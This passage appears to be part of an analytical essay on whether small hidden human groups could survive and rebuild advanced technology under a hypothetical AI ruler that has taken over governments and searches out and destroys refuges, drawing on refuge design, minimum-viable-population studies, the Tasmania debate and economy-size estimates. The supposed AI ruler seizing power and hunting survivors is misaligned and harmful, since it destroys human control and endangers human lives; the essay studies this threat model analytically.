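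A group of volunteers who wanted to build refuges limited their stated goal to reducing the risk of extinction from "non-agentic sources", meaning dangers that have no aims of their own. When they discussed their plans, one participant asked how often a bunker would need to be well hidden, for instance in a war where automated weapons searched for shelters. Another view was that some later shelters should be very secret, but the first should not.

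### Hazards and opponents

A refuge against an opponent has to resist something that can look for it, learn from failure and try again. Natural hazards such as asteroids can also recur, but they don't seek out survivors, so a refuge against them only has to resist whatever arrives.

In Hanson's second formula, the severity S is fixed before anyone takes shelter and doesn't depend on how many people remain. That is why a few hardy or well-hidden people can survive almost anything. If the danger were a ruler determined to leave no survivors, S would keep rising while anyone was alive, and the slow decline in survivors would not be reassuring.

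The same problem affects Turchin and Green's reply to Beckstead. They object that he underestimates refuges, because disasters small enough to survive are much more common than disasters that kill everyone. Asteroids about 10 km across are about 30 times rarer than 1 km ones, and 100 km asteroids are about 30 times rarer again. If a submarine could save people only from impacts of around 10 km, about 97% of impacts would be too small for it to matter, 3% would be in the range where it helps, and only 0.1% would be too large. But this argument depends on nobody choosing the size of the disaster, whereas a ruler chooses how hard to search. Turchin and Green also say that the pattern doesn't hold for every kind of catastrophe.

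A long recovery, which would hardly matter on an empty planet, is also much more dangerous when a ruler is searching for refuges. Suppose that a ruler destroys any refuge it finds and has a chance *p* of finding a particular one in any given year. The refuge then lasts *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, the refuge has about a 37% chance of lasting a century and a 5% chance of lasting three. For an even chance of lasting the 20,000 years that Hanson allowed for recovery, *p* would have to stay below about 1 in 29,000. A constant *p* is a simplification, since a ruler could get better at searching or lose interest.

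Extra refuges also add less protection against a hostile opponent than against a volcano, because one captured refuge might contain the plans for the others. Jebari thought that rich and middle-income countries could each afford at least one, but an AI ruler that had taken over those governments would have their files.

### Which features carry over

Some of the designers' features would still help against an AI ruler, and others would lose most of their value.

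| Feature | Against a passive hazard | Against a ruler that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from cities | Reduces exposure to blast, infection and looters | Delays discovery, unless the ruler's machines go everywhere |
| Depth and strong walls | Stop blast and radiation | Do little once the ruler knows the location |
| Secrecy | Keeps desperate people out | Essential, and much harder to achieve |
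| Own food, water and power | Let people wait for conditions to improve | Still essential, for a much longer wait |
| Permanent crew | Removes the need for a warning | Still useful, but each change of crew adds people who know the location |
| Watching the outside | Shows when it is safe to leave | Helps only if the ruler weakens, leaves or loses interest |
| Tools and libraries | Speed up recovery | May be impossible to use without attracting attention |

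Self-sufficiency is the feature that carries over best to hostile opponents, because people who need nothing from outside have less reason to make contact. Surface independence carries over only partly. It would protect people if the surface became unlivable, but it depends on complicated equipment that a group cut off for generations would have to maintain without suppliers.

Secrecy is the feature of a refuge that changes most when the threat is an AI ruler rather than looters. Jebari's shelter would have to stay secret while its crew of 150 changed every year, so about 1,500 people would have served there within a decade, not counting the builders, suppliers and officials. A secret shared that widely might still be safe enough from looters. But the American government couldn't keep even its bunker for Congress, beneath a resort in West Virginia, secret from one journalist, and an AI ruler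 could read everything the builders had left on record.

A shelter built before the takeover is therefore more likely to be tolerated than hidden, whatever its designers intended. Jebari would stock his shelter with manufacturing equipment so that its people could quickly rebuild industry when they came out. That equipment would be the best to have after an asteroid impact, but it could give an AI ruler a reason to stop tolerating the shelter. Hanson's hunter-gatherers would give the ruler much less reason to act, as would the uncontacted peoples, who already live that way without a shelter. However, they would also have to develop the most before they could challenge anyone.

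## How many people a hidden group needs to last

The three hundred people in the valley could die out even if nobody ever comes for them. Premise (2) says the survivors last for generations. Biologists have spent decades estimating how many animals a rare species needs to last that long, and a smaller number of researchers have asked the same about people, often those on hypothetical spaceships.

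### What a minimum depends on

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a stated chance of surviving for a stated time. Brook, Traill and Bradshaw, in *Minimum viable population sizes and global extinction risk are unrelated*, simulated 1,198 species and found that the median species needed 1,377 individuals for a 90% chance of lasting 100 years. Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, used a stricter standard, a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations (about a thousand years for humans), and got a median of 4,169. The methods also differed, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole gap.

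Chance variation in births and deaths is one danger that small groups face and large ones can mostly ignore. In a hamlet where ten children grow up together, there is about an 11% chance that eight or more are the same sex, and some of them will then have nobody to marry. Among a hundred children, a split that lopsided practically never happens.

A single disaster can kill most of a group. *Extinction of the human species* cites an estimate that epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The same death rate would reduce a hidden group of 300 people to 30.

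The slowest danger is genetic. In a small closed group, everyone soon becomes related to everyone else. Children are then more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents, which lowers health and fertility. Geneticists call this *inbreeding depression*. The group also loses genetic variety that it might need against a new disease. A disaster that shrinks the group speeds up inbreeding, which lowers the number of births and shrinks the group further. *Genetics in conservation management* (Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook, 2014) calls this feedback an "extinction vortex".

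### How fast a small group loses variety

The head count is a poor guide to the genetic danger because some people are too old to have children, some never have any, and a few have ten. Geneticists therefore use the *effective population size*, N<sub>e</sub>, the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, numbers stay constant and everyone is equally likely to become a parent. Frankham and colleagues estimate that the effective size of wild species averages 0.1 to 0.2 of the head count. At that ratio, the valley's three hundred people have an effective size of 30 to 60. The ratio might be higher for humans if most couples had families of similar size.

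The standard measure of variety is heterozygosity, H, the share of genes for which a person has inherited two different versions. An idealised population of N<sub>e</sub> people carries 2N<sub>e</sub> copies of each gene. Two copies drawn at random for a child therefore have a 1 in 2N<sub>e</sub> chance of coming from the same copy in the generation before. The population loses that fraction of its variety each generation, so after t generations

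H(t) = H(0) × (1 − 1/(2N<sub>e</sub>))<sup>t</sup>.

With an effective size of 50, a group keeps 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, of its genetic variety after 20 generations, which is roughly 500 years. With an effective size of 500, it keeps about 98%. The valley's population would keep between 71% and 85%.

An 18% loss corresponds to an inbreeding coefficient of 18% for the average villager. The coefficient is 6.25% for a child of first cousins, 12.5% for a child of half-siblings and 25% for a child of full siblings. So after five centuries, the average member of a group with an effective size of 50 would be more inbred than a child of half-siblings but less inbred than a child of full siblings, even if nobody had ever married a close relative.

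### The 50/500 rule

In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed two thresholds that became known as the 50/500 rule. An effective population size of 50 should prevent inbreeding depression in the short term, and 500 should preserve a population's ability to evolve indefinitely. According to Frankham and colleagues, "short term" meant about five generations, and the 50 was based on animal breeders' opinions and limited data from domestic and laboratory animals.

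Franklin reached 500 by asking when new mutations would add variety as fast as chance removed it. If V<sub>A</sub> is the inherited variation in some trait and V<sub>m</sub> is the amount that mutation adds each generation, the two balance when

V<sub>m</sub> = V<sub>A</sub> / (2N<sub>e</sub>).

An effective size of 500 is therefore enough if mutation replaces a thousandth of the variation in each generation.

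Frankham and colleagues want to at least double both numbers, to 100 and 1,000. Five generations at an effective size of 50 produce an inbreeding coefficient of about 5%. Studies of wild animals suggest that each one carries about 12 "lethal equivalents", meaning hidden harmful genes whose combined effect, if fully expressed, would equal twelve deaths. The usual formula takes half that number, so fitness (survival and reproduction together) falls to

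e<sup>−6 × 0.05</sup> ≈ 0.74,

a loss of 26%. Limiting the loss to 10% would take an effective size of 142. Frankham and colleagues settled on "at least 100" because the data are thin and because natural selection can remove some of the harmful genes. The calculation assumes conditions in the wild, where inbreeding generally does more damage than in captivity. Farmers with stores and houses are probably somewhere in between.

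Other geneticists dispute the larger numbers. Jamieson and Allendorf (2012) argue that people confuse the reasons for 50 with the reasons for 500, and that genetics alone can't justify minimum populations in the thousands. Franklin and others objected to doubling the two numbers, and Frankham's group defended the change in a letter, *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*. Rogstad and Pelikan mention a proposal for an effective population size as high as 5,000.

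At the ratio of effective to actual population size for wild species, an effective size of 50 means 250 to 500 people, 100 means 500 to 1,000, and 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000. The valley barely meets the lowest of these thresholds. But Frankham and colleagues say that populations with an effective size below 1,000 are not doomed in the short to medium term, though they will gradually become less able to cope with a changing environment.

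### Why the animal figure transfers poorly

The median of 4,169 summarizes many species and doesn't show how many people a hidden group would need. Traill and colleagues started with 529 sources and kept 141 of them, covering 212 species, and then adjusted each estimate to the same standard, with inbreeding and catastrophes included. The 95 mammal species in the survey have a median of 3,876. The 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129 is for the median of all the species, so a particular species could need a number outside that range.

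Traill and colleagues also tested whether a species' traits could predict its minimum viable population. Body weight, fertility, generation length, social grouping, range and several other traits together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. They conclude that the minimum depends on the particular population and that there are "no simple short-cuts". We therefore can't infer a figure for humans from the figures for other mammals of our size.

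Unlike most animals, people can also store grain, nurse the sick, keep track of who is related to whom and notice when their village is shrinking. A group with no alternative might reasonably accept less than a 99% chance of lasting.

### Simulated bands

Models of human groups give much lower numbers. *A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations* (White, 2017) simulated the births, marriages and deaths of individual people, under rules based on real hunter-gatherers. Groups of more than about 150 people rarely died out within 400 years. Looser marriage rules helped smaller groups survive, because women spent less of their fertile lives unmarried.

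White found no support for the idea that a population needs 500 people, a figure anthropologists had long treated as a benchmark. Joseph Birdsell had found that Australian groups sharing a dialect clustered around that size, but many of them had fewer than 200 members. Martin Wobst's 1974 simulation led to an estimate of 175 to 475 people.

White's 150 is an optimistic figure for the valley, though. The model has no geography, so any two single people can meet, and it includes only normal swings in births, deaths and the balance of the sexes. It also lowers everyone's risk of death when the group falls below a set size. If the set size is 150 and only 100 people are left, each person's risk falls by a third. That might be realistic for foragers who were short of game, but a farming village that lost a third of its workers could easily become more dangerous.

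In an earlier simulation by the anthropologist John Moore, which White describes, a group's survival depended heavily on its birth rate. When fertility was low, groups that started with 4 to 60 people always died out. When it was high, some groups of ten survived the first dangerous years and then grew quickly. A small hidden group is therefore safest if it grows, but a larger group is more likely to attract attention.

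### Simulated crews

The estimates for space travel range from 22 to 44,000 people. They are useful here because a spaceship is more isolated than almost any community on Earth. *Water and air consumption aboard interstellar arks* (2020) suggests that the simulation behind several of these estimates could equally describe an island or an isolated tribe.

Moore thought that a 200-year voyage should begin with 150 to 180 people, according to the astrophysicist Frédéric Marin in *HERITAGE* (2017). But *World ships* (2020) reports that when Marin simulated a crew of 150, it had shrunk to about a third of its original size by the end of the voyage and had unhealthy levels of inbreeding.

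At the other extreme, Smith's *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014) puts the number of people needed for a five-generation voyage of about 150 years at 14,000 to 44,000. Smith recommended 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age. A 2013 draft, *Interstellar Migration Ship Population*, arrives at 40,000 by "roughly averaging" several figures. Smith also gave a minimum of 10,000, saying that this many people could "survive even a bad disease sweep" (quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations*, 2014).

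Much of Smith's figure is a safety margin, because he assumes at least one severe catastrophe on the way and wants the travellers to arrive in good health and in large enough numbers to start again. The loss of genetic variety during the voyage can't explain numbers that large. By the formula above, a population with an effective size of 1,000 would keep 99.75% of its variety over five generations.

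*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulates a voyage of 6,300 years and finds that a starting crew of 98 is enough. When women had two children on average, a crew of 150 died out after about a tenth of the voyage and a crew of 14,000 died out by around year 1,300, because two children are too few when some people are infertile or die young. In later simulations, women could have three children on average while fewer than 450 people were on board, and new pregnancies stopped at 450 until deaths made room. Under this rule, and with a ban on any inbreeding, a starting crew of 50 lasted the whole voyage in about half of the runs, and a starting crew of 98 did so in all of them.

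The ban on inbreeding can't have been as strict as it sounds, because the crew would all be distant relatives many times over. At 36 years per generation, 6,300 years is 175 generations, and even an effective population size of 450 would lose about 18% of its genetic variety in that time. Marin and Beluffi leave out mutation, selection and genetic drift, and they call 98 a lower limit. Their one disaster kills 30% of the crew in year 2,500, when any surviving crew has long since filled the ship. A disaster in the first century might have changed the answer. Their model also assumes that someone has the authority to tell every couple whether they may have a child, and only when the woman is between 32 and 40.

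Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, ignores genetics and counts hours of work. Settlers on Mars can survive if

Σ r<sub>i</sub> / n<sup>α<sub>i</sub></sup> < the working hours each person has,

where r<sub>i</sub> is the time that task i would take a person living alone, n is the number of settlers and α<sub>i</sub> measures how much they save by sharing the task. Salotti sets α at 0.7 for managing the air, because one system can serve many people, and at 0.3 for farming, because every extra person eats. The answer is 110 people, which Salotti calls a rough estimate.

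There also seems to be a slip in it. Salotti allows ten hours in 24 for sleep, meals and washing, but then calculates the time available for work from those ten hours instead of the other fourteen. With the published task times, the inequality gives about 250 people if we keep the slip and a little over 90 if we correct it. The valley has free air and ready-made soil, so its people could get by with less work than Martians. (An advanced economy would need far more people, and a small group can lose skills as well as genes.)

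*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) gives the lowest figure, 22 settlers for a stable mining colony. But the colony only had to last 28 years with at least ten people alive, and it received food and sometimes new settlers from Earth. Larger starting crews of 26 and 38 failed in the study's five runs, so luck probably decided the result.

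| Estimate | People | Time | What the group has to manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | About 150 | 400 years | Chance swings in births, deaths and marriages |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | About 150 years | Good genetic health despite a severe catastrophe |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Finding unrelated partners under strict birth rules |
| Salotti | 110 | Long term | Enough hours for all the necessary work |
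| Arguello and colleagues | 22 | 28 years | Stress and accidents, with help from Earth |

The longest voyage in the table has one of the smallest crews, so the length of the voyage doesn't explain why the estimates vary. They differ mainly in what they assume can go wrong. Smith plans for a catastrophe at any point and arrives at tens of thousands of people, while the models that give about a hundred either include no catastrophe or set it at a favorable time.

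### Real founders

Some real populations have grown from very few people. Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, used DNA from nine places in the genome to estimate how many people founded the Amerind-speaking populations of the Americas. The estimated effective size was fewer than 80, about 1% of that of the ancestral Asian population. Effective size is not a head count, so this does not mean that fewer than 80 people crossed from Siberia. At the ratio of effective size to head count for wild species, an effective size of 80 would mean roughly 400 to 800 people.

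The number of founders is also uncertain. Fagundes, Tagliani-Ribeiro and colleagues still found no consensus in *How strong was the bottleneck associated to the peopling of the Americas?* (2018). *From Few to Many* (2005) notes that researchers disagree about whether people migrated more than once, and later arrivals would have brought new genes. Most importantly, the founders had two continents to expand into, unlike a hidden group. The evidence is also biased toward groups that survived, because a group of the same size that died out would have left no descendants to test.

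Pitcairn Island, in the South Pacific, is a much smaller case. Nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled there in 1790 with six Polynesian men and about a dozen Polynesian women. Within about ten years, violence and illness had killed all but one of the men. Few of the models include this danger. But the women and more than twenty children survived. They were completely alone for only 18 years, until an American ship found them in 1808, and a few outsiders later married into the community. By 1856 there were nearly 200 islanders, too many for the island to support. The present population of about fifty depends on supply ships and British money.

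The settlement on Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic, began with a handful of people who stayed behind when a British garrison left in 1817. Passing ships brought more, including five women from Saint Helena in 1827. In 1885, when the island had only about a hundred inhabitants, fifteen men drowned while rowing out to trade with a ship. Shipwrecked sailors later settled there and married. When the volcano erupted in 1961, ships took everyone to safety, and most of the islanders returned two years later.

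Both islands show that a few dozen people can found a community that lasts for two centuries, but not that they can do it alone. Outsiders brought spouses, goods and eventually rescue, all of which a hidden group would have to do without.

### A number for the valley

A few hundred people who can all meet and marry seem to be enough for a group just to survive for several centuries. They would need a good mix of ages, few close relatives among the founders, a healthy birth rate and no early disaster that killed most of them. The valley's 300 people are twice White's figure, so they have a fair chance if the ruler leaves them alone. The refuges that Hanson and Jebari designed, for 100 and about 150 people, have a much smaller margin. For a thousand years or more, a group of several thousand would be far safer and would roughly meet the standard that biologists apply to animals. Moore thought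 that no group was large enough to be sure of success when fertility was low, and that even a badly placed one might last for centuries, so neither 300 nor 3,000 is a threshold.

All this assumes that the three hundred people live together. If they live in ten hamlets of thirty that have no contact with each other, each hamlet is a separate population, and thirty is in the range where Moore's low-fertility groups always died out.

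If people marry between the hamlets, the total population of the hamlets starts to matter. Many hunter-gatherers lived this way. White notes that their foraging groups often had fewer than 35 members for at least part of the year, too few to sustain themselves over many generations, and that kinship, exchange and travel bound the groups into a larger population. A common rule of thumb in conservation is that one migrant per generation is enough to keep groups from drifting too far apart genetically. Finding husbands and wives takes more contact. Only about five young people would come of age each decade in a hamlet of thirty, and most of them would be siblings or cousins, so nearly every marriage would require a journey to another valley.

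Separate hamlets, like separate enclaves, spread the risk of a local disaster. But the hamlets need travel between them to be viable, and that travel weakens the protection. Travellers can carry disease from one valley to the next, and an AI ruler that noticed a traveller could trace the route to the hamlets at both ends.

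## What it takes to rebuild advanced technology

Three hundred people might survive in the valley for centuries without making a light bulb. For premise (3) to hold, they or their descendants must keep or rebuild advanced technology. That takes an *industrial base*, meaning the people, skills, machines, energy and materials needed to make a given technology and to replace the tools that make it. Replacing the tools is the hard part. A smith can do a lot of useful work with a steel file, but files wear out. Making a new one takes good steel, a hard chisel to cut the teeth and a fire at the right heat to harden them, and somebody has to make the steel and the chisel too. If the villagers brought a lathe but can't make its parts, they can use it only until the spares run out.

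### A toaster from raw materials

The designer Thomas Thwaites tried to build a toaster from scratch while he was a student at the Royal College of Art in London. *How I built a toaster -- from scratch* describes a toaster he had bought for £3.94, which had 400 parts made of more than a hundred materials. He had about nine months, so he settled for five: steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel.

Thwaites started with steel. A professor at the Royal School of Mines explained the process, and Thwaites phoned an iron mine to ask for ore. Following a 15th-century method, he built a furnace from a chimney pot, some hair-dryers and a leaf blower. He called this "about the level of technology we can manage when we're acting alone" on his website, as quoted by Marketplace (2009). The furnace produced something like iron, but the metal shattered when he hammered it, according to Metropolis' *The Cost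 of Convenience*. He then found a 2001 patent on industrial smelting, switched to microwave ovens, and went through three before he had enough iron.

Thomas Thwaites got copper for his toaster by collecting water from puddles in Wales and passing a current through it. He hoped to make plastic from oil, but chemists convinced him that this was too hard for a beginner, so he melted down plastic rubbish to form the case. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* puts the total cost at £1,187.54. Make's *Text Tool* (2011) reports that he was too scared to plug the toaster into the mains, so he connected it to a desktop power supply. The elements felt hot, but not hot enough to toast bread.

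Thwaites was a beginner working for nine months, so his results are weak evidence of what a village could do in fifty years. People smelted iron in villages for thousands of years, and Thwaites thought he would probably have managed it by the old method after a few more tries. But he relied on the industrial base at nearly every step, even though he was trying to do without it. He had access to a working mine, a patent, a professor, mains electricity and a shop that sold microwave ovens, none of which the villagers have.

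An advanced chip is far harder to make than a toaster. It starts with silicon that has at most about one foreign atom in a billion. A factory then spends months building up billions of transistors in hundreds of steps. The finest patterns require a machine that only one company makes, ASML in the Netherlands. The machine produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and focuses it with mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. All these machines contain chips, so a group that had lost its last chip couldn't rebuild the current factory directly. It would have to work up through cruder generations of equipment, as the industry did.

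This dependence is recent. In *Insufficient Data*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross (2010) points out that the crew of an early 19th-century sailing ship could maintain it in every significant way with the tools and skills they had on board. Nobody can do that with an airliner, or probably with a car. Stross guesses that designing and building a space suit takes hundreds of people, if not thousands.

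### What books leave out

The villagers might have brought a library, but it would help them much less than one might expect. Books can't fully convey *tacit knowledge*, the part of a skill that is hard to put into words, such as how a weld should look or how wet the clay should feel. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that written instructions always depend on this knowledge, because no instructions are ever complete. People acquire it by working alongside someone skilled, so it is lost when the last expert dies without an apprentice.

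César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how economies accumulate knowledge, argues that one person can hold only a little of it. He calls the amount one person can know a *personbyte*. *César Hidalgo on personbytes and knowledge networks* (Zuckerman, 2011) describes a 2011 talk in which he asked whether someone with a bad dental infection would rather have a good article on root canal surgery or a dentist. The dentist also needs people who know how to make drills and X-ray machines. A root canal therefore takes many personbytes, most of them held by people the patient never meets.

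One kind of skill also can't substitute for another. *Knowledge is non-fungible* (2022) compares pieces of knowledge to letters of an alphabet, which are useful in combination but can't replace each other. If a group's only glassmaker dies, having thirty good shepherds doesn't help it make glass.

Hidalgo's best example for the valley is the founding of Donetsk, where the industrialist John Hughes set out to make pig iron, one of the simplest forms of iron, on an empty plain in the Russian Empire. In Thought Economics' *César Hidalgo on The Laws of Knowledge*, Hidalgo says that Hughes packed seven ships with equipment and about a hundred people who knew the work. A hundred people is a third of the valley's population, including children. Hughes brought all this to make a single basic product, and he could still reach the rest of the 19th-century economy by ship.

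Skills also fade when nobody uses them. Hidalgo cites estimates that knowledge decays by 3% to 6% a month, which works out at 31% to 52% a year (he describes it as nearly 50%). Part of the loss comes from workers leaving, which is rare in a closed valley, so the villagers might forget more slowly. But they would have to practise every skill they wanted to keep, including ones with no present use. Hidalgo's example is the Ise shrine in Japan. Builders reconstruct it every 20 years, with the previous generation working beside the next, which preserves the ability to build it. The villagers could perhaps keep up one or two traditions like that while growing their food.

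Larger societies can keep more knowledge than one person can learn by dividing it among specialists. Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, simulated what happens when a small society does this. In their model, people invent tools at a steady rate, and a tool is more likely to be lost when fewer people know it. Specialists form guilds that share no tools with each other. At steady state, a guild of 100 people had between 306 and 395 tools, while a guild of ten had between 0 and 12, so the smaller guild sometimes lost all its tools.

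Ben-Oren and colleagues calculate that splitting a population into two guilds increases its total knowledge only when each half has more than about 170 people. The valley's three hundred people would therefore know more in total if everyone learned the same things. Dividing into ten guilds helps only with more than 813 people. The exact thresholds depend on assumed rates of invention and loss, but they found the same general pattern with other values. If the pattern is right, a village of three hundred is too small to specialise safely, and advanced technology depends almost entirely on specialised knowledge.

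### Tasmania

Tasmania is the most debated case of a society that may have lost technology because it was small and isolated. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) lists bone tools, fitted winter clothing, fishhooks, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs among the things its people had probably lost, or never developed, by the time Europeans arrived. Their toolkit had about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of those and hundreds more. At one site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools.

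Henrich's explanation doesn't suppose that Tasmanians were any less clever than anyone else. In his model, everyone who learns a skill tries to copy the best practitioner. Most of them fall short, but a few do better by luck or experiment, and the best of those becomes the one whom the next generation copies. A large group nearly always has somebody who matches or beats the old master. A small group often doesn't, so its standard slips a little each time. Let *N* be the number of learners, α the amount by which a typical learner falls short of the master, and β the spread of the learners' results. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

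Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The group keeps the skill only if

N > e<sup>α/β − 0.577</sup>.

Because of the exponential, harder skills need far more learners. If α is five times β, the group needs about 83 learners. At seven times it needs about 620, and at ten times about 12,400. Henrich estimated that Tasmania's 4,000 people included about 800 learners for a typical skill, after he left out children, the old and whichever sex didn't practise it. In the same proportion, the valley has 60 learners, so it would lose even the first of these three skills. Nobody has measured α and β for a real craft, so these figures only illustrate how steeply the requirement rises.

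The model also predicts that easy skills can improve while hard ones decay, and Tasmanian stone tools did get somewhat finer. Henrich compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder but had at least twice as many people, who were in contact with larger groups to the north. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothes.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject nearly all of this. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make, requiring little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If isolation destroyed the hardest skills first, we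 would expect these to have disappeared before bone points.

Vaesen and colleagues also object to how the model assumes people learn. In small societies, children mostly learn from their parents, and if everyone learned only that way, group size would make no difference. A group that noticed its skills slipping could also practise more. Of eight studies that tested population size against a rival explanation, such as the risk of food shortages, only two found that larger populations had more complex technology.

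Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already dealt with learning from parents. If people copy the best practitioner a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the rate at which skills change is multiplied by *p*, but the number of learners needed to keep those skills stays the same unless *p* is exactly zero. They cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups accumulated more know-how. They also objected that the negative studies counted only the people within each group, even though the groups were in contact with their neighbours and the theory concerns everybody who shares information. They left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper and said that little depended on it.

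I think the archaeological evidence is too thin to support the claim that Tasmanians forgot their hardest skills, and the critics' objection about bone points is hard to answer.

Among farmers and herders, though, the link with population size looks firmer. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that the larger of 40 such groups had richer and more complex toolkits, and Mark Collard is also one of the critics of Henrich's model. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicts toolkits better than population density does. The valley's people are farmers with no neighbours to learn from, so the population sharing information is only as large as their own. But they can write things down, and they know that forgetting is a danger.

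### How many people a modern economy needs

We can't estimate how many people it takes to run a chip factory from stone-age toolkits. In 2010, Stross made a well-known guess at the minimum number of people needed to maintain the current level of technology, with a lower bound of 100 million. He reasons that civil aviation alone might need half a million specialists, and that even a tiny speciality needs a training system. If the world needs only 500 people in some niche, which is already more than the valley's population, it has to train about 20 new ones a year, and somebody has to teach them.

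Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010) reports his upper bound as a billion people, roughly the population of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones. The same post gives a "seat-of-the-pants" estimate that a world of a billion people, mostly from rich countries, would be about 15% poorer than the world of 2010.

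The economist John Q (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, used history to reach a similar upper bound. In the second half of the 20th century, the rich countries of the OECD made nearly everything a modern economy needed, apart from some raw materials, and their combined population didn't reach a billion until 1980. He also estimated a figure of 600 million from the American economy, allowing 400 million people for the United States, 100 million elsewhere to produce its imports, and another 100 million to supply those workers.

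These upper bounds are fairly solid because economies of that size existed and worked. They show how many people have been enough, not how many are necessary. The lower bound is much weaker because Stross supported it with examples and didn't count occupations. John Q repeats it without testing it, which adds no independent evidence. The true minimum could easily be several times smaller or larger.

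What it takes also depends on what a hidden group wants to build, since it wouldn't need every modern technology, such as airliners. Great Britain had steam engines and cotton mills in 1801 with a population of about ten million, although it imported its cotton and drew on science from across Europe. But steam engines wouldn't threaten an AI ruler, and the technology that might is among the hardest to build.

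### How long growth would take

Suppose that an enclave of 1,000 people sets out to reach Stross's 100 million by having children. At a steady growth rate *r*, the time it takes is

t = ln(100,000,000 / 1,000) / r = 11.5 / r.

At 2% growth a year, this takes about 575 years, and at 1%, about 1,150. Starting from the valley's three hundred adds another 60 years at 2%.

| Growth per year | Years from 1,000 to 10 million | Years from 1,000 to 100 million |
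|---|---|---|
| 3% | 305 | 385 |
| 2% | 460 | 575 |
| 1% | 920 | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 11,500 |

The 2% row is optimistic. The world's population grew at about that rate for a few years in the 1960s, with modern medicine and fertilisers. Between the year 1 and 1800, it grew by less than 0.1% a year on average. Small groups on empty land can grow faster than 2% for a while, as the Pitcairn Islanders did, but they ran out of land within a lifetime or two.

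A lack of land would also stop the valley's population from reaching 100 million. At the density of Great Britain in 1801, about 46 people per square kilometre, that many people would fill about four times the area of France. After 200 years of 2% growth, the original thousand would already number about 55,000, too many for a hidden village. The growth calculation therefore holds only if the ruler either fails to notice a new country or tolerates it.

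### Recovery when nobody is in charge

After a pandemic or a nuclear war, there would be good reasons to expect survivors to rebuild eventually. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the climate settled at the end of the last ice age, so it probably wasn't a fluke. The survivors would already have crops and animals that took early farmers thousands of years to breed. They would know that germs cause disease and that a magnet moving past a coil makes a current, which would save them centuries of trial and error. They would also have books, broken machines to copy, and cities full of refined metal. Some optimists estimate that it would take a century to get back to something like ancient Athens and perhaps another to industrialise.

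Industrialisation is less certain to happen again than farming. Farming began independently several times, but the Industrial Revolution began once, in Britain, and other countries learned from it. A society rich enough to feed some thinkers might still not use them for science or engineering.

A group rebuilding industry would also have less fuel within reach, because earlier generations took the most accessible coal and oil. Much of what is left lies deep underground or under the sea, and extracting it takes modern machines and fuel. People have also mined most of the richest ores. These shortages would not necessarily prevent rebuilding. Some coal still lies near the surface, Brazil makes iron with charcoal today, and rivers can drive mills and generators. Scrap would make up for much of the missing ore, although it rusts and some is lost each time people melt it down. Growing wood for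 charcoal takes a lot of land, so industry might restart more slowly and on a smaller scale.

Hidden groups under an AI ruler would lack much of what survivors of an ordinary collapse could use to rebuild. The scrap is in the cities, which the ruler occupies, and an expanding robot economy would have its own uses for it. The ruler also has the surface coal, the mines, the large rivers and nearly all the good farmland. After an ordinary collapse, people would survive in many places, so only one group would have to restart industry, and the others could trade with it and copy it. People in a single hidden valley would have nobody to trade with. Survivors of an ordinary collapse could also fail, wait five hundred years and try again. The villagers could not count on that chance, because the ruler controls their surroundings and is changing them.

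The villagers still have their knowledge, their livestock, some woodland and a stream. These might support a forge, a sawmill and, in time, a small generator wound with salvaged copper. If the ruler disposed of its waste carelessly, the villagers might find materials in it better than any human factory ever made, though they might not be able to repair anything they found.

### Stored AI in place of missing workers

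The population estimates all assume that people do the work. One reader replied to John Q's post that, with the right automation, 500,000 to a million people could support an advanced civilization. This is also a guess, and even if it is right, an enclave of 1,000 growing at 2% a year would need about 345 years to reach a million, only 230 years less than it would need to reach 100 million.

A more ambitious version of the objection is that an enclave with a capable AI and enough robots might not need to grow at all. The AI ruler's own economy would prove that industry can run without any people, so Stross's 100 million applies only to industry that depends on human labour. The villagers could have brought in a copy of an AI model, since some developers publish theirs for anyone to download.

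According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *The 3 Laws of Knowledge* (2025), Hidalgo thinks it is completely wrong to suppose that people can store knowledge by writing it in a book or training an AI on it. In his view, knowledge needs the right people and constant exercise. His objection seems stronger against books than against AI. Unlike a book on smelting, a model with a camera can inspect a cracked casting, suggest that the charcoal was damp, and answer follow-up questions. It would make up for many of the specialists the valley lacks.

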